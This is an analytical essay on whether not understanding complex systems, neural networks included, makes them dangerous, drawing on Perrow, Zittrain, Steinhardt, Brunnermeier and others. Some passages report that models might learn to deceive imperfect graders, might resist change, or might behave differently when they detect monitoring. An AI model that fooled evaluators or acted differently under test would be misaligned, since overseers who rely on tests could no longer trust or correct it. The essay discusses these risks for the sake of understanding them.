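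Perrow's theory does not imply that the tin trade is dangerous, because a can manufacturer facing a shortage can wait, run down its stock or switch to a substitute. Options like these make a system loosely coupled. For Perrow, not understanding a system matters most when it can do serious damage before anyone has time to work out what is happening.

### Someone had understood it

Some engineers understood how an accident like the one at Three Mile Island could happen before it did. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company considering buying a similar reactor, described in a memo how operators might see the pressuriser filling and wrongly cut the flow of water to the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had his memo in November 1977, and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, had it the following April.

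Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made the same mistake in September 1977, after the same kind of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox investigated and proposed warning every plant with this equipment. His memo went from office to office for months. When a colleague asked about it at the water cooler, the manager responsible said something like "it's okay, no problem", and the colleague wasn't sure which problem he meant.

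So the danger was opaque to the operators but not to everyone. A critic could reasonably say that the industry needed a better way of passing on warnings more than it needed a theory of inevitable accidents. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only afterwards. The commission was receiving about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and had no good way of analysing them. Even operators who had read the memo would have had to recognise that they were in the type of accident it described. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer sent out new instructions, but these proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the manufacturer revised them to be closer to the old ones.

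Critics of Perrow often say that a determined analyst can redescribe almost any accident to fit his theory, since most disasters involve several small faults and somebody who was confused. Perrow does say that the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. But he made these judgements after the fact, and even Three Mile Island is not an obvious fit. He writes that nobody does anything seriously wrong in the purest kind of normal accident, yet he also reports that the plant had left three auxiliary pumps out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal regulations, and that people throughout the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

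The criticism shows that stories alone cannot establish the theory. A fair test would place systems on the chart first and then count their accidents. Later statistical studies attempt roughly this. Perrow's exclusions also limit what the theory can explain. If he is right about them, people understood the causes of four of the most famous disasters of the 1980s well enough to have prevented them.

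### Intellectual debt

Perrow remarked in his book that in chemical plants and similar systems, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argues that people who use something before they know why it works take on a kind of debt, which they repay when they find the explanation. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, but Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995.

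He adapted the idea from *technical debt*, a programmers' term for quick fixes that make software harder to maintain later. In 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a routine update to the program that processed its transactions. Millions of customers could not withdraw cash or make payments, and the bank took days to work out what had gone wrong.

Zittrain thinks machine learning lets people run up intellectual debt much faster, because a trained network can give useful answers in almost any field without supplying a theory. Its users also can't tell where it will stop working. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. Someone with a theory of what makes a cat, based on features like whiskers and ears, would know which changes should matter. When a theory starts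 to fail, people also get some warning that the situation is unfamiliar.

The debts grow when people join systems together. Zittrain's example is a used biology book that two sellers were offering on Amazon in 2011, the cheaper copy for just over 1.7 million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why by watching the prices. Each day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The other seller probably did not own a copy and planned to buy one if a customer appeared, so its software charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a book that starts at 50 dollars passes 1.7 million after 44 rounds.

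The number of possible interactions also rises much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting groups of three or more. Zittrain makes this point about drugs, whose bad combinations are often discovered only once patients are taking them.

The book story is good evidence that connected systems can go wrong, but weaker evidence about intellectual debt. Each pricing rule fits on one line, and neither seller needed a theory to understand its own, but neither knew the other's. An outsider with a calculator worked out what was happening in a few days, which would have been much harder if both sellers had been using neural networks.

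The word "debt" also suggests that relying on things we don't understand will eventually have bad consequences. But people took aspirin for 98 years before anyone could explain how it worked, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by waiting. Zittrain himself says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation, and he is happy for people to use unexplained pizza recipes. He wants a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can investigate the most important ones first. This seems sensible, though nobody knows how large the debt is, as a borrower normally would.

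### Systems that adapt

Unlike a pricing rule, some systems change when someone tries to correct their effects. In *Complex systems are hard to control*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that neural networks, like markets, ecosystems and cultures, are *complex adaptive systems*, which have many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to one another.

He gives examples of interventions that backfired or made little difference. A city builds a highway to reduce congestion, and the road attracts so many new drivers that traffic gets worse. A park introduces a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator eats native species too. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when cases fell, so many policies had surprisingly little effect on the infection rate.

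Engineers usually make things safe with reliable parts, separate modules and backups. Steinhardt thinks these methods are not enough for complex adaptive systems. Parts that constantly influence one another are hard to separate. Spare capacity can cancel out an intervention, as when a city closes one street and the traffic moves to the next. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse.

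Steinhardt compares training AI to treating an infection with antibiotics. A low dose lets some bacteria survive and evolve resistance, so it is safer to give enough to kill them all. Similarly, if developers train a model with error-prone human graders and improve the graders gradually, the model could learn to fool the early ones and then get better at deception as the grading improves. He thinks starting with good graders would be safer, because a model that had never deceived anyone successfully would have to change a great deal to begin.

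Unlike drivers and animals, though, a single unit in a neural network has no goals of its own. Steinhardt replies that groups of units might come to act like agents, and compares them to compulsions in the human brain, which can resist a person's efforts to stop them. He also points out that a deployed model is part of a larger system that includes its users, some of whom try to get around the model's safeguards. The point about users is much easier to accept, since people plainly do this. He conceded that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks, but expected them to appear.

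One commenter called Steinhardt's thesis "weakly circular" because people define a complex system partly as one that is hard to understand, which already makes it hard to control. (Steinhardt says that GPT-4 produced many of his examples and reasons, and the commenter took this as a sign that such models are fairly easy to control.) The objection is fair if "complex" is used loosely, but Steinhardt's definition mentions only interaction and adaptation. *A neural network undergoing gradient-based training as a complex system*, a post on the Alignment Forum, avoids the circularity in another way, by arguing that a network in training qualifies as complex under a framework others had already set out.

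If complexity is defined independently of how hard a system is to control, "complex systems are hard to control" could be false, and a list of failures is not enough to support it. Steinhardt chose interventions because they went wrong, just as Read chose a pencil because pencils get made. The commenter adds that most of the examples show only one attempt. A central bank that has set interest rates too low can raise them and learn from the result.

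It is also unclear how much ignorance contributed to these failures. Understanding helps with traffic, because planners who know that new roads attract drivers can allow for it. In the pandemic, however, people could understand why infections stayed level and still be unable to change it. Not understanding a system and not being able to control it are different problems, even if they often occur together.

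### Powerful black boxes

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, make the link from incomprehension to catastrophe explicit. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, here a risk to humanity as a whole.) Their argument has four premises:

1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers make current AI systems by repeatedly modifying random systems towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms those systems end up using.
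3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic.

The second premise describes the AI systems of 2024, but it is still broadly true. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that developers still do not know exactly how their models think. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable, but this describes uncertainty about the future rather than opacity.

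Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, agrees with something close to the first premise. He wrote that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025). Grace and her co-authors list the objection that people seem to develop many drugs by trial and error, with little idea of the mechanism. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the same objection, but with biological products instead of drugs. For example, farmers were breeding better cattle long before anyone knew about genes.

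I find this objection convincing against the word "unprecedented", but it doesn't weaken the rest of the argument much. If there is a long record of unexplained technology, people can check whether it has caused more trouble than explained technology, and the third premise might hold. Most of the argument depends on that premise, and Grace and her co-authors offer no evidence for it.

### Grown, not crafted

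In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to believe the third premise in the case of AI. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that modern AIs violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. Amodei uses nearly the same phrase as the chapter title, crediting it to his co-founder Chris Olah, and compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. The developers set the conditions but do not choose the resulting structure.

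In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, and roughly how changing one would affect the program's behavior. The engineers would not have put in a part without knowing what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares think that reading a language model's weights gives knowledge at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and even a complete answer about quantum fields would be no use.

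In a 2024 demonstration, a language model said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were active, and in both, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

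This is the strongest form of the black-boxes argument because it explains how the danger would arise. Training selects for behaviour on the training examples, and many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose a program has to turn 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9. Squaring works, but so does the rule x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), since the extra part is zero for all three examples. For 10, though, squaring gives 100 and the other rule gives 604. Unlike a programmer who wrote the rule, a developer who trained the program knows only that it passed on 1, 2 and 3, and would have to test other numbers or look inside to find out which rule it uses.

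The contrast between crafted and grown systems is less sharp than the slogan makes it sound. People crafted the bank software that failed in 2012, and by then nobody could quickly explain how it worked. Growing things is not always alarming either, since people have long grown crops for food. But farmers have thousands of years of experience with wheat, and a new model may be only weeks old when it reaches the public. I think the argument from growth gives a good reason to expect surprises from AI, particularly in situations unlike its training, but is a much weaker guide to how bad they will be.

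### How much danger?

Grace and her co-authors also raise this problem in their second objection, which is that even if not understanding AI makes it riskier than other technologies, the risk to humanity might still be negligible. If a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and our ignorance multiplies that chance by ten, it is still only one in 100,000.

An AI researcher, replying on LessWrong to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, accepted that a very powerful system that stayed entirely inscrutable would make bad outcomes more likely, but "not by much". The researcher did not think people need to fully interpret a model for it to be both powerful and safe.

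Yudkowsky and Soares rely on more than incomprehension when they argue that surprises from AI would lead to extinction. According to a review in Lawfare, their conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Not understanding neural networks bears most directly on alignment. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI works could still have good reasons, from computer security or military planning, to think that it could or couldn't seize power.

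Experts on AI risk seem to worry more about other risks than about opacity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Lack of transparency was one of the 24 risks the experts considered, but it was not among the five they most often picked as a top concern, or among the five they judged most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

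Even so, the experts gave all 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% average chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may be too high, because people who answer surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

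Opacity is also hard to rank against the other risks, because it mostly does harm by stopping people from noticing or correcting something else, whereas a cyberattack does harm directly. One respondent argued that dangerous capabilities emerge as AI systems grow, "which makes them difficult to predict and control". That answer counts towards the severity of dangerous capabilities, although it is partly a complaint that nobody understands the systems well enough to foresee those capabilities.

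## The case that what counts is whether someone can check

If opacity does harm mainly by hiding faults, it should matter less where people can find them another way. A driver who knows nothing about brakes can have a mechanic test them. Some people therefore think one person's ignorance of a system is little cause for worry, as long as somebody can test its results, trace its failures and hold someone responsible for them.

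### Relying on people who know

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended believing things on other people's word. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding, but he had no evidence for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to collect it for all of them.

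Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. Suppose Ann has studied the evidence on smoking and Ben has not. If Ben has good reasons to believe that Ann has good reasons for her view, then he has good reasons to share it. His reasons are unusual because they are about Ann, not smoking. Hearing about her research doesn't make the case against cigarettes any stronger. So a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

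Hardwig also thought that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will mostly end up with cruder beliefs than one who defers. He made an exception when the layperson has reason to doubt the expert's honesty, for example because the expert stands to gain from the answer or is covering for a colleague.

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily high-energy light produces certain short-lived particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical changes the result might call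 for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig says readers can conclude either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that the community knows it and no single member does.

The physicists had good reason to trust the number anyway. They had met to argue over how to analyse the data, and one of them expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years, which would probably expose any bad mistake.

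A layperson has a harder time, since telling a real expert from a fake one often takes expertise. Hardwig suggests asking other experts, but admits that this only lengthens the chain of trust and that a careful person can still be fooled. His argument shows that trust can be reasonable, but not that it is reasonable in any particular case. If nobody can say why a neural network gave an answer, it is also unclear who is at the end of the chain. It may be the person who tested the network, if test results are good enough evidence without an explanation.

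### When more detail would change nothing

The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, defines understanding in a way that allows for this. A person understands something, relative to a question, if their model of it gives an answer that no further correct detail would change enough to matter.

To make this precise, he lets the question fix three things: the quantity *a* that the person wants to know, the set *I* of changes in circumstances under which the answer still has to hold, and a tolerance ε, the largest error that makes no difference. A model M then counts as understanding if

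‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ of the model and every change of circumstances i in *I*.

Suppose someone wants to know, to within ten seconds, how long a two-kilowatt kettle takes to boil a litre of water that starts at 20°C. A simple model that uses only the kettle's power and the heat the water absorbs gives about 167 seconds. Including the heat that escapes through the sides might add a few seconds, which is within the tolerance, so the simple model is good enough. The same model fails on the more demanding question of how long boiling takes both there and 3,000 metres up a mountain, where water boils at about 90°C and accounting for the lower boiling point gives about 147 seconds.

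Brunnermeier uses aspirin as an example. Drug companies sold it from 1899, and doctors learned its effects from their patients and from statistics. The pharmacologist John Vane gave the first scientific explanation of how it works in 1971, which did not change how doctors prescribed it. (Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, presumably referring to a finer level of detail.) By Brunnermeier's definition, society had understood aspirin all along for the purpose of prescribing it.

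He concedes that nobody can conclusively verify that they understand something in this sense, because a later refinement might always overturn the answer. Aspirin illustrates this better than he shows. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. In 1950 people had a good enough model to judge whether aspirin would help an adult's headache, but not whether it was safe for a child with flu, and they could not have told which of these questions their model was good for. Still, researchers discovered the danger without needing Vane's mechanism, by comparing children who had fallen ill with children who had not.

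Brunnermeier then extends the definition to groups. A group understands something *collectively* if its members' partial models would together answer the question, and if each member can justifiably trust the institutions that connect those models. The trust is justified when each part has at least one member who understands it, and when the institutions let people evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. The 99 physicists seem to meet these conditions. Institutions can fail in this role, as the rating agencies that vouched for mortgage bonds did before 2008.

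AI fares worse under the definition than the aspirin story suggests. Brunnermeier thinks people could treat aspirin as a black box because its effects were stable and a drug does not adapt, plan or fabricate evidence about itself. He worries that AI agents may do all three, and may come to predict people much better than people can predict them.

### Trusting a process for its record

Humphreys argued that nobody can follow all the steps of a large computer simulation. If believing a result requires checking every step that led to it, then scientists are not justified in believing simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, avoid that conclusion by dropping the requirement. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso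 machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but if the cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's is more likely to be good too.

*Computational reliabilism* is Durán and Formanek's version of Goldman's reliabilism for computer simulations. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman did not require people to know that the process was reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons.

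One source of evidence that a simulation is reliable is *verification and validation*. Engineers verify a simulation by showing that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements. Another source is *robustness*, which means that models built in different ways agree. Researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with one model that represented individual people and another that represented whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The population model predicted an epidemic 5–10% larger, and the researchers could explain the difference by its leaving out most of the detail about who meets whom. The remaining sources are the history of similar methods, including their failures, and the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

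A good record is evidence of reliability but is not reliability itself. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of the theory, treats reliability as a tendency to get things right over a suitable range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. It compares an algorithm to a microscope. Biologists trust what they see through a microscope because it works properly, they know how to use it, and other people have confirmed the observations.

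Each of these checks needs checking too. For example, a simulation might agree with measurements that were wrong. Durán and Formanek accept this, and write that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. This is Hardwig's problem applied to instruments instead of people. In practice, researchers stop checking when they reach something nobody has a specific reason to doubt, which is probably the best anyone can do.

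### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have long worked this way. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. A doctor guessing how a drug will affect an elderly patient with two other illnesses relies on impressions that no colleague can inspect. Aristotle noticed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than those who know only the theory.

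Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as they could because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to a patient, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. If explanations in medicine are often less reliable than trials, an explanation may be the wrong thing to demand from a diagnostic program. Suppose an opaque program finds 950 of 1,000 people who have a disease, and a program that doctors can follow finds 900. Choosing the second means missing 50 more patients.

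Some authors have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice" for this reason. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends the preference, arguing that clinicians may favour a system they can interpret over a more accurate black box. This could matter even to someone who cares only about accuracy. If unaided doctors would find 850 of the 1,000 patients, and half the doctors ignore the opaque program, the overall result is 900, the same as if every doctor used the interpretable one.

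A pneumonia case is harder for both sides. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowers their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

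People who put testing first can reply that the network had correctly learned who dies *given the usual treatment*, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. They would have regulators approve a program only for the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This seems right, but it depends on somebody noticing that the two questions are different. The network would have done very well on a test against past records. Testing alone would have exposed the problem only if a hospital had tried using the scores to make decisions about real patients.

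### Conditions nobody has tested

The pneumonia case illustrates the main objection to relying on tests, that they show how a system performs only in conditions like those tested. If a program gets 3,000 test cases right without an error, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, since a program with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of such a run (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). But this calculation holds only if future cases resemble the test cases.

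*Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) describes a well-known program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was accurate on its test images, but it identified wolves by the snow in the background, so it would probably have failed on a wolf standing in grass. Brunnermeier imagines a similar problem in finance. A trading program trained on decades of falling interest rates might simply learn to hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall, and its results would look excellent until rates rose.

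It is also sometimes unclear what to compare a system with. When a doctor and a program disagree, computational reliabilism seems to recommend following the more reliable one. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that in many high-stakes decisions nobody knows which is more reliable.

Defenders of the approach can say they never promised more than this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the reasons that reliability provides "defeasible", meaning later evidence can overturn them, and ties them to the context in which people use the system. Durán and Formanek themselves warn against taking a method that has succeeded in one field and using it in a completely different one.

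Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, reply more fully by spelling out when astronomers could trust an opaque program. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, collects data faster than its scientists can analyse it. A black hole image they published in 2024 used observations from 2018. Neural networks could speed up the work, but astronomers cannot observe a black hole up close to check whether the image is right.

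Doboszewski and Elder ask that the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and that researchers keep track of the biases each method may introduce. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Scientists should also test the program on cases that other methods have already studied, and rely on it alone only in those cases. For example, it could monitor a black hole that astronomers have already imaged, at about the same resolution. In other cases, they should trust its results only when independent methods agree with them.

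These conditions rule out relying on some results. A program called PRIMO produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. It fills gaps in the observations with patterns it learned from simulations. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail, because no independent method can confirm it. They also think it would be hard to use PRIMO as an independent check on the older methods, since some of its assumptions come from those methods' results.

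Their reply is convincing for black holes, but someone still needs some understanding to judge whether a new case falls within the explored territory. The users of the wolf program presumably thought their cases did, because they were still showing it pictures of wolves. They did not know that snow mattered too. In another of Doboszewski and Elder's examples, researchers trained a network to estimate, from a single simulated galaxy, how much matter the universe contains. It was accurate to within about 10%, but not with galaxies from a different set of simulations. Both sets were supposed to represent the same kind of universe, and because the network is opaque, nobody can easily tell which difference between them caused the failure.

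A further problem is that a system may be able to tell when it is being tested. Brunnermeier cites experiments from 2024 in which language models changed their behaviour in response to signs that someone was monitoring them. The researchers had set up the situations to provoke this, so the experiments do not show how common it is in ordinary use. But if a model can recognise a test, it may behave differently there than in ordinary use, even if the questions are identical.

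### Proofs that a computer checks

All these difficulties arise because people use past answers to judge the next one. They would mostly disappear if someone could check each new answer directly, as is often possible in mathematics.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss a problem about *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points, written as rows of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With rows of eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 points until researchers used a language model to find one with 512. Nobody can say how the model came up with it, but that hardly matters, because the result can be checked. For any two points, exactly one third point would break the rule, so a checker only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm each time that the third point is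 not in the collection.

A long proof is harder to check than a list of points. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one. The computer took more than a month to examine 1,834 cases, more than anyone could go through by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, because the proof depended on a machine being reliable. Duede and Davey disagree, arguing that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing at every point, and that they would have done the same themselves with enough time and patience. A neural network that had never misjudged a map would give good evidence for the theorem, but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say what reasoning it had carried out.

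Their solution is to leave the network opaque and make the checker transparent. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets you conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". The checker confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each line applies a rule correctly. In Lean, a fairly small program called the *kernel* does this in the same way whether a person, a language model or a random process wrote the proof. A proof with millions of lines may be too long for anyone to read, but people can read and test the kernel.

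The kernel does not check whether the theorem means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so there is a valid proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would come away with a false belief. So people still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. They also have to trust that the kernel has no bugs and that nobody has slipped in an extra axiom.

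A mistake in a definition can be harder to spot than a misleading minus sign. Suppose someone proves in Lean that a program can solve a hard problem quickly. If the formal definition of a computing step lets a program do unlimited work in one step, the theorem is easy to prove and worthless, even though the kernel accepts every line.

A shorter proof that people can follow gives them another way to catch such a mistake. It can also show them why the theorem is true, which a million-line proof may not. People often need to understand this before they can use the proof's ideas on other problems.

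Brunnermeier reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thinks AI is increasingly good at finding and formally verifying proofs, but weak at explaining them and working them into textbooks and mature theories. Tao calls this mismatch "proof indigestion".

Brunnermeier adds that a verified proof nobody can absorb is correct but remains outside collective understanding. Such a proof is still enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but it is nearly useless to someone who hopes to use its ideas elsewhere.

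### After something goes wrong

Few systems outside mathematics come with a proof, so people also need to learn from failures. Schliesser (2026) argues in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that language models make this harder. One reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator or mountain bike worked. Another, writing as "oldster", replied that the first reader's ignorance was irrelevant and that the question was whether "the relevant experts" could reconstruct the causes of a failure, which they generally can for bicycles and refrigerators.

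Air crashes pass this test fairly well. Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can find out what the plane was doing, and investigators often piece the wreckage together too. They don't always identify a single cause. Schliesser quotes George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, as saying that being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough to guard against it. Investigators can do this because they have a list of possible causes, such as a cracked blade or a blocked pipe, and know how each could bring down a plane.

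Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out an allergy. A nurse relies on the summary and gives the patient a drug the patient is allergic to. Investigators can establish all of that, but they may not be able to find out why the model left out the allergy. If they can't, they won't know whether it will do the same with other allergies, with long records, or only with records worded in a certain way.

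Schliesser writes that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder. That is true of most models as people now use them, but a recording might not help much, since engineers can already trace a model's calculations without being able to explain its answer. An investigator who sees oil pressure falling on a flight recorder knows what that means for the engine, but nobody can interpret most of the numbers inside a model that way.

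Some of the other readers were less worried. One compared relying on a language model to relying on a human expert, whose reasoning is also hidden. Schliesser agreed with the comparison, but a third reader answered that people have far more experience of how humans go wrong. Another pointed out that when a model does something strange, its developers can write related test questions to see how widespread the problem is. In the hospital, they could take a thousand records, move the allergy to different places and count how often the summary leaves it out. This could identify the conditions in which the model fails without explaining why, and crash investigators cannot do the same with real planes.

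Checking a system can lead a company to stop using it, even when the company cannot repair the fault it finds. A commenter on Schliesser's post recalls that Amazon built a program to assess job applicants, and that it marked down CVs containing words associated with women because the company had tended to hire and promote men. According to the commenter, Amazon had a good idea of what in the data was responsible, but repeated retraining did not remove the bias, and the company eventually abandoned the program.

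Someone can also be held responsible when nobody knows the cause. Brunnermeier notes that opacity makes an automated decision harder to diagnose and contest, but the organisations that build and use the system are still accountable. A court could order the hospital to compensate the patient without hearing evidence about how the neural network works. The hospital and its supplier would then have a strong reason to prevent the next mistake, but might still not know how.

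## When not understanding something makes danger more likely

Testing a system takes time and money, so people often have to decide how worried to be before anyone has tested it. Sometimes all they know is that somebody doesn't understand the system. How much this should worry them depends on who that person is and why they don't understand it.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds. If 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and 950 are safe, the odds that one picked at random is dangerous are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Suppose we then learn something about the system. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable that observation is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Bayes's rule says:

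odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however alarming it sounds.

Here is an example with invented figures. A layperson tries to understand each of the 1,000 systems and fails on 99% of the dangerous ones and 97% of the safe ones. A group of experts fails on 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. All the owners could easily explain their systems, but 80% of those with dangerous systems decline to, compared with 10% of those with safe systems.

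| Observation | Dangerous systems (of 50) | Safe systems (of 950) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layperson fails to understand it | 49.5 | 921.5 | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| The experts fail to understand it | 30 | 190 | 3 | 13.6% |
| The owner declines to explain it | 40 | 95 | 8 | 29.6% |

The layperson's failure barely changes the chance of danger, which was 5% to begin with. Even if the layperson had failed on every dangerous system, the chance would have risen only to about 5.1%, because failure is so common on the safe ones too. The owner's refusal raises the chance much more, to about 30%, but most owners who refuse (95 out of 135) still have safe systems, because there are so many more safe systems than dangerous ones.

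When the experts fail and the owner also refuses, multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the experts fail equally often whether or not the owner refuses, both among dangerous systems and among safe ones. In that case, the combined ratio is 3 × 8 = 24 and the chance of danger is 56%. But if the experts failed because the owner would not show them the files, multiplying counts much of the same evidence twice.

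### Zips and can openers

People understand everyday objects much less well than they think, which may make the layperson's 97% look too high. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. They first taught people to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener. Next, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, with each step causing the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings had fallen.

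Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate their understanding of how things work, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "how does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

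The experiments did not measure danger, so we can't use them to determine whether the right figure is 97% or 80%. They do show that failing to explain something is normal, even when it is as harmless as a zip.

People can fail to understand something without noticing. They rarely notice that they can't explain how a zip works, because they use zips every day, but they are much more likely to notice with something unfamiliar, such as a new medical scanner. The feeling of not understanding is therefore partly a sign of novelty. If new things are more dangerous than old ones, the feeling could still be weak evidence of danger, but it would be better to ask how long people have been using the thing.

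### When experts fail

An expert's failure to understand a system should be stronger evidence of danger than a non-expert's, because experts succeed more often. There is also reason to expect experts to fail more often on dangerous systems. When they understand a system and see a fault in it, somebody will often repair the fault or withdraw the system. The dangerous systems still in use will then tend to be ones that experts could not understand.

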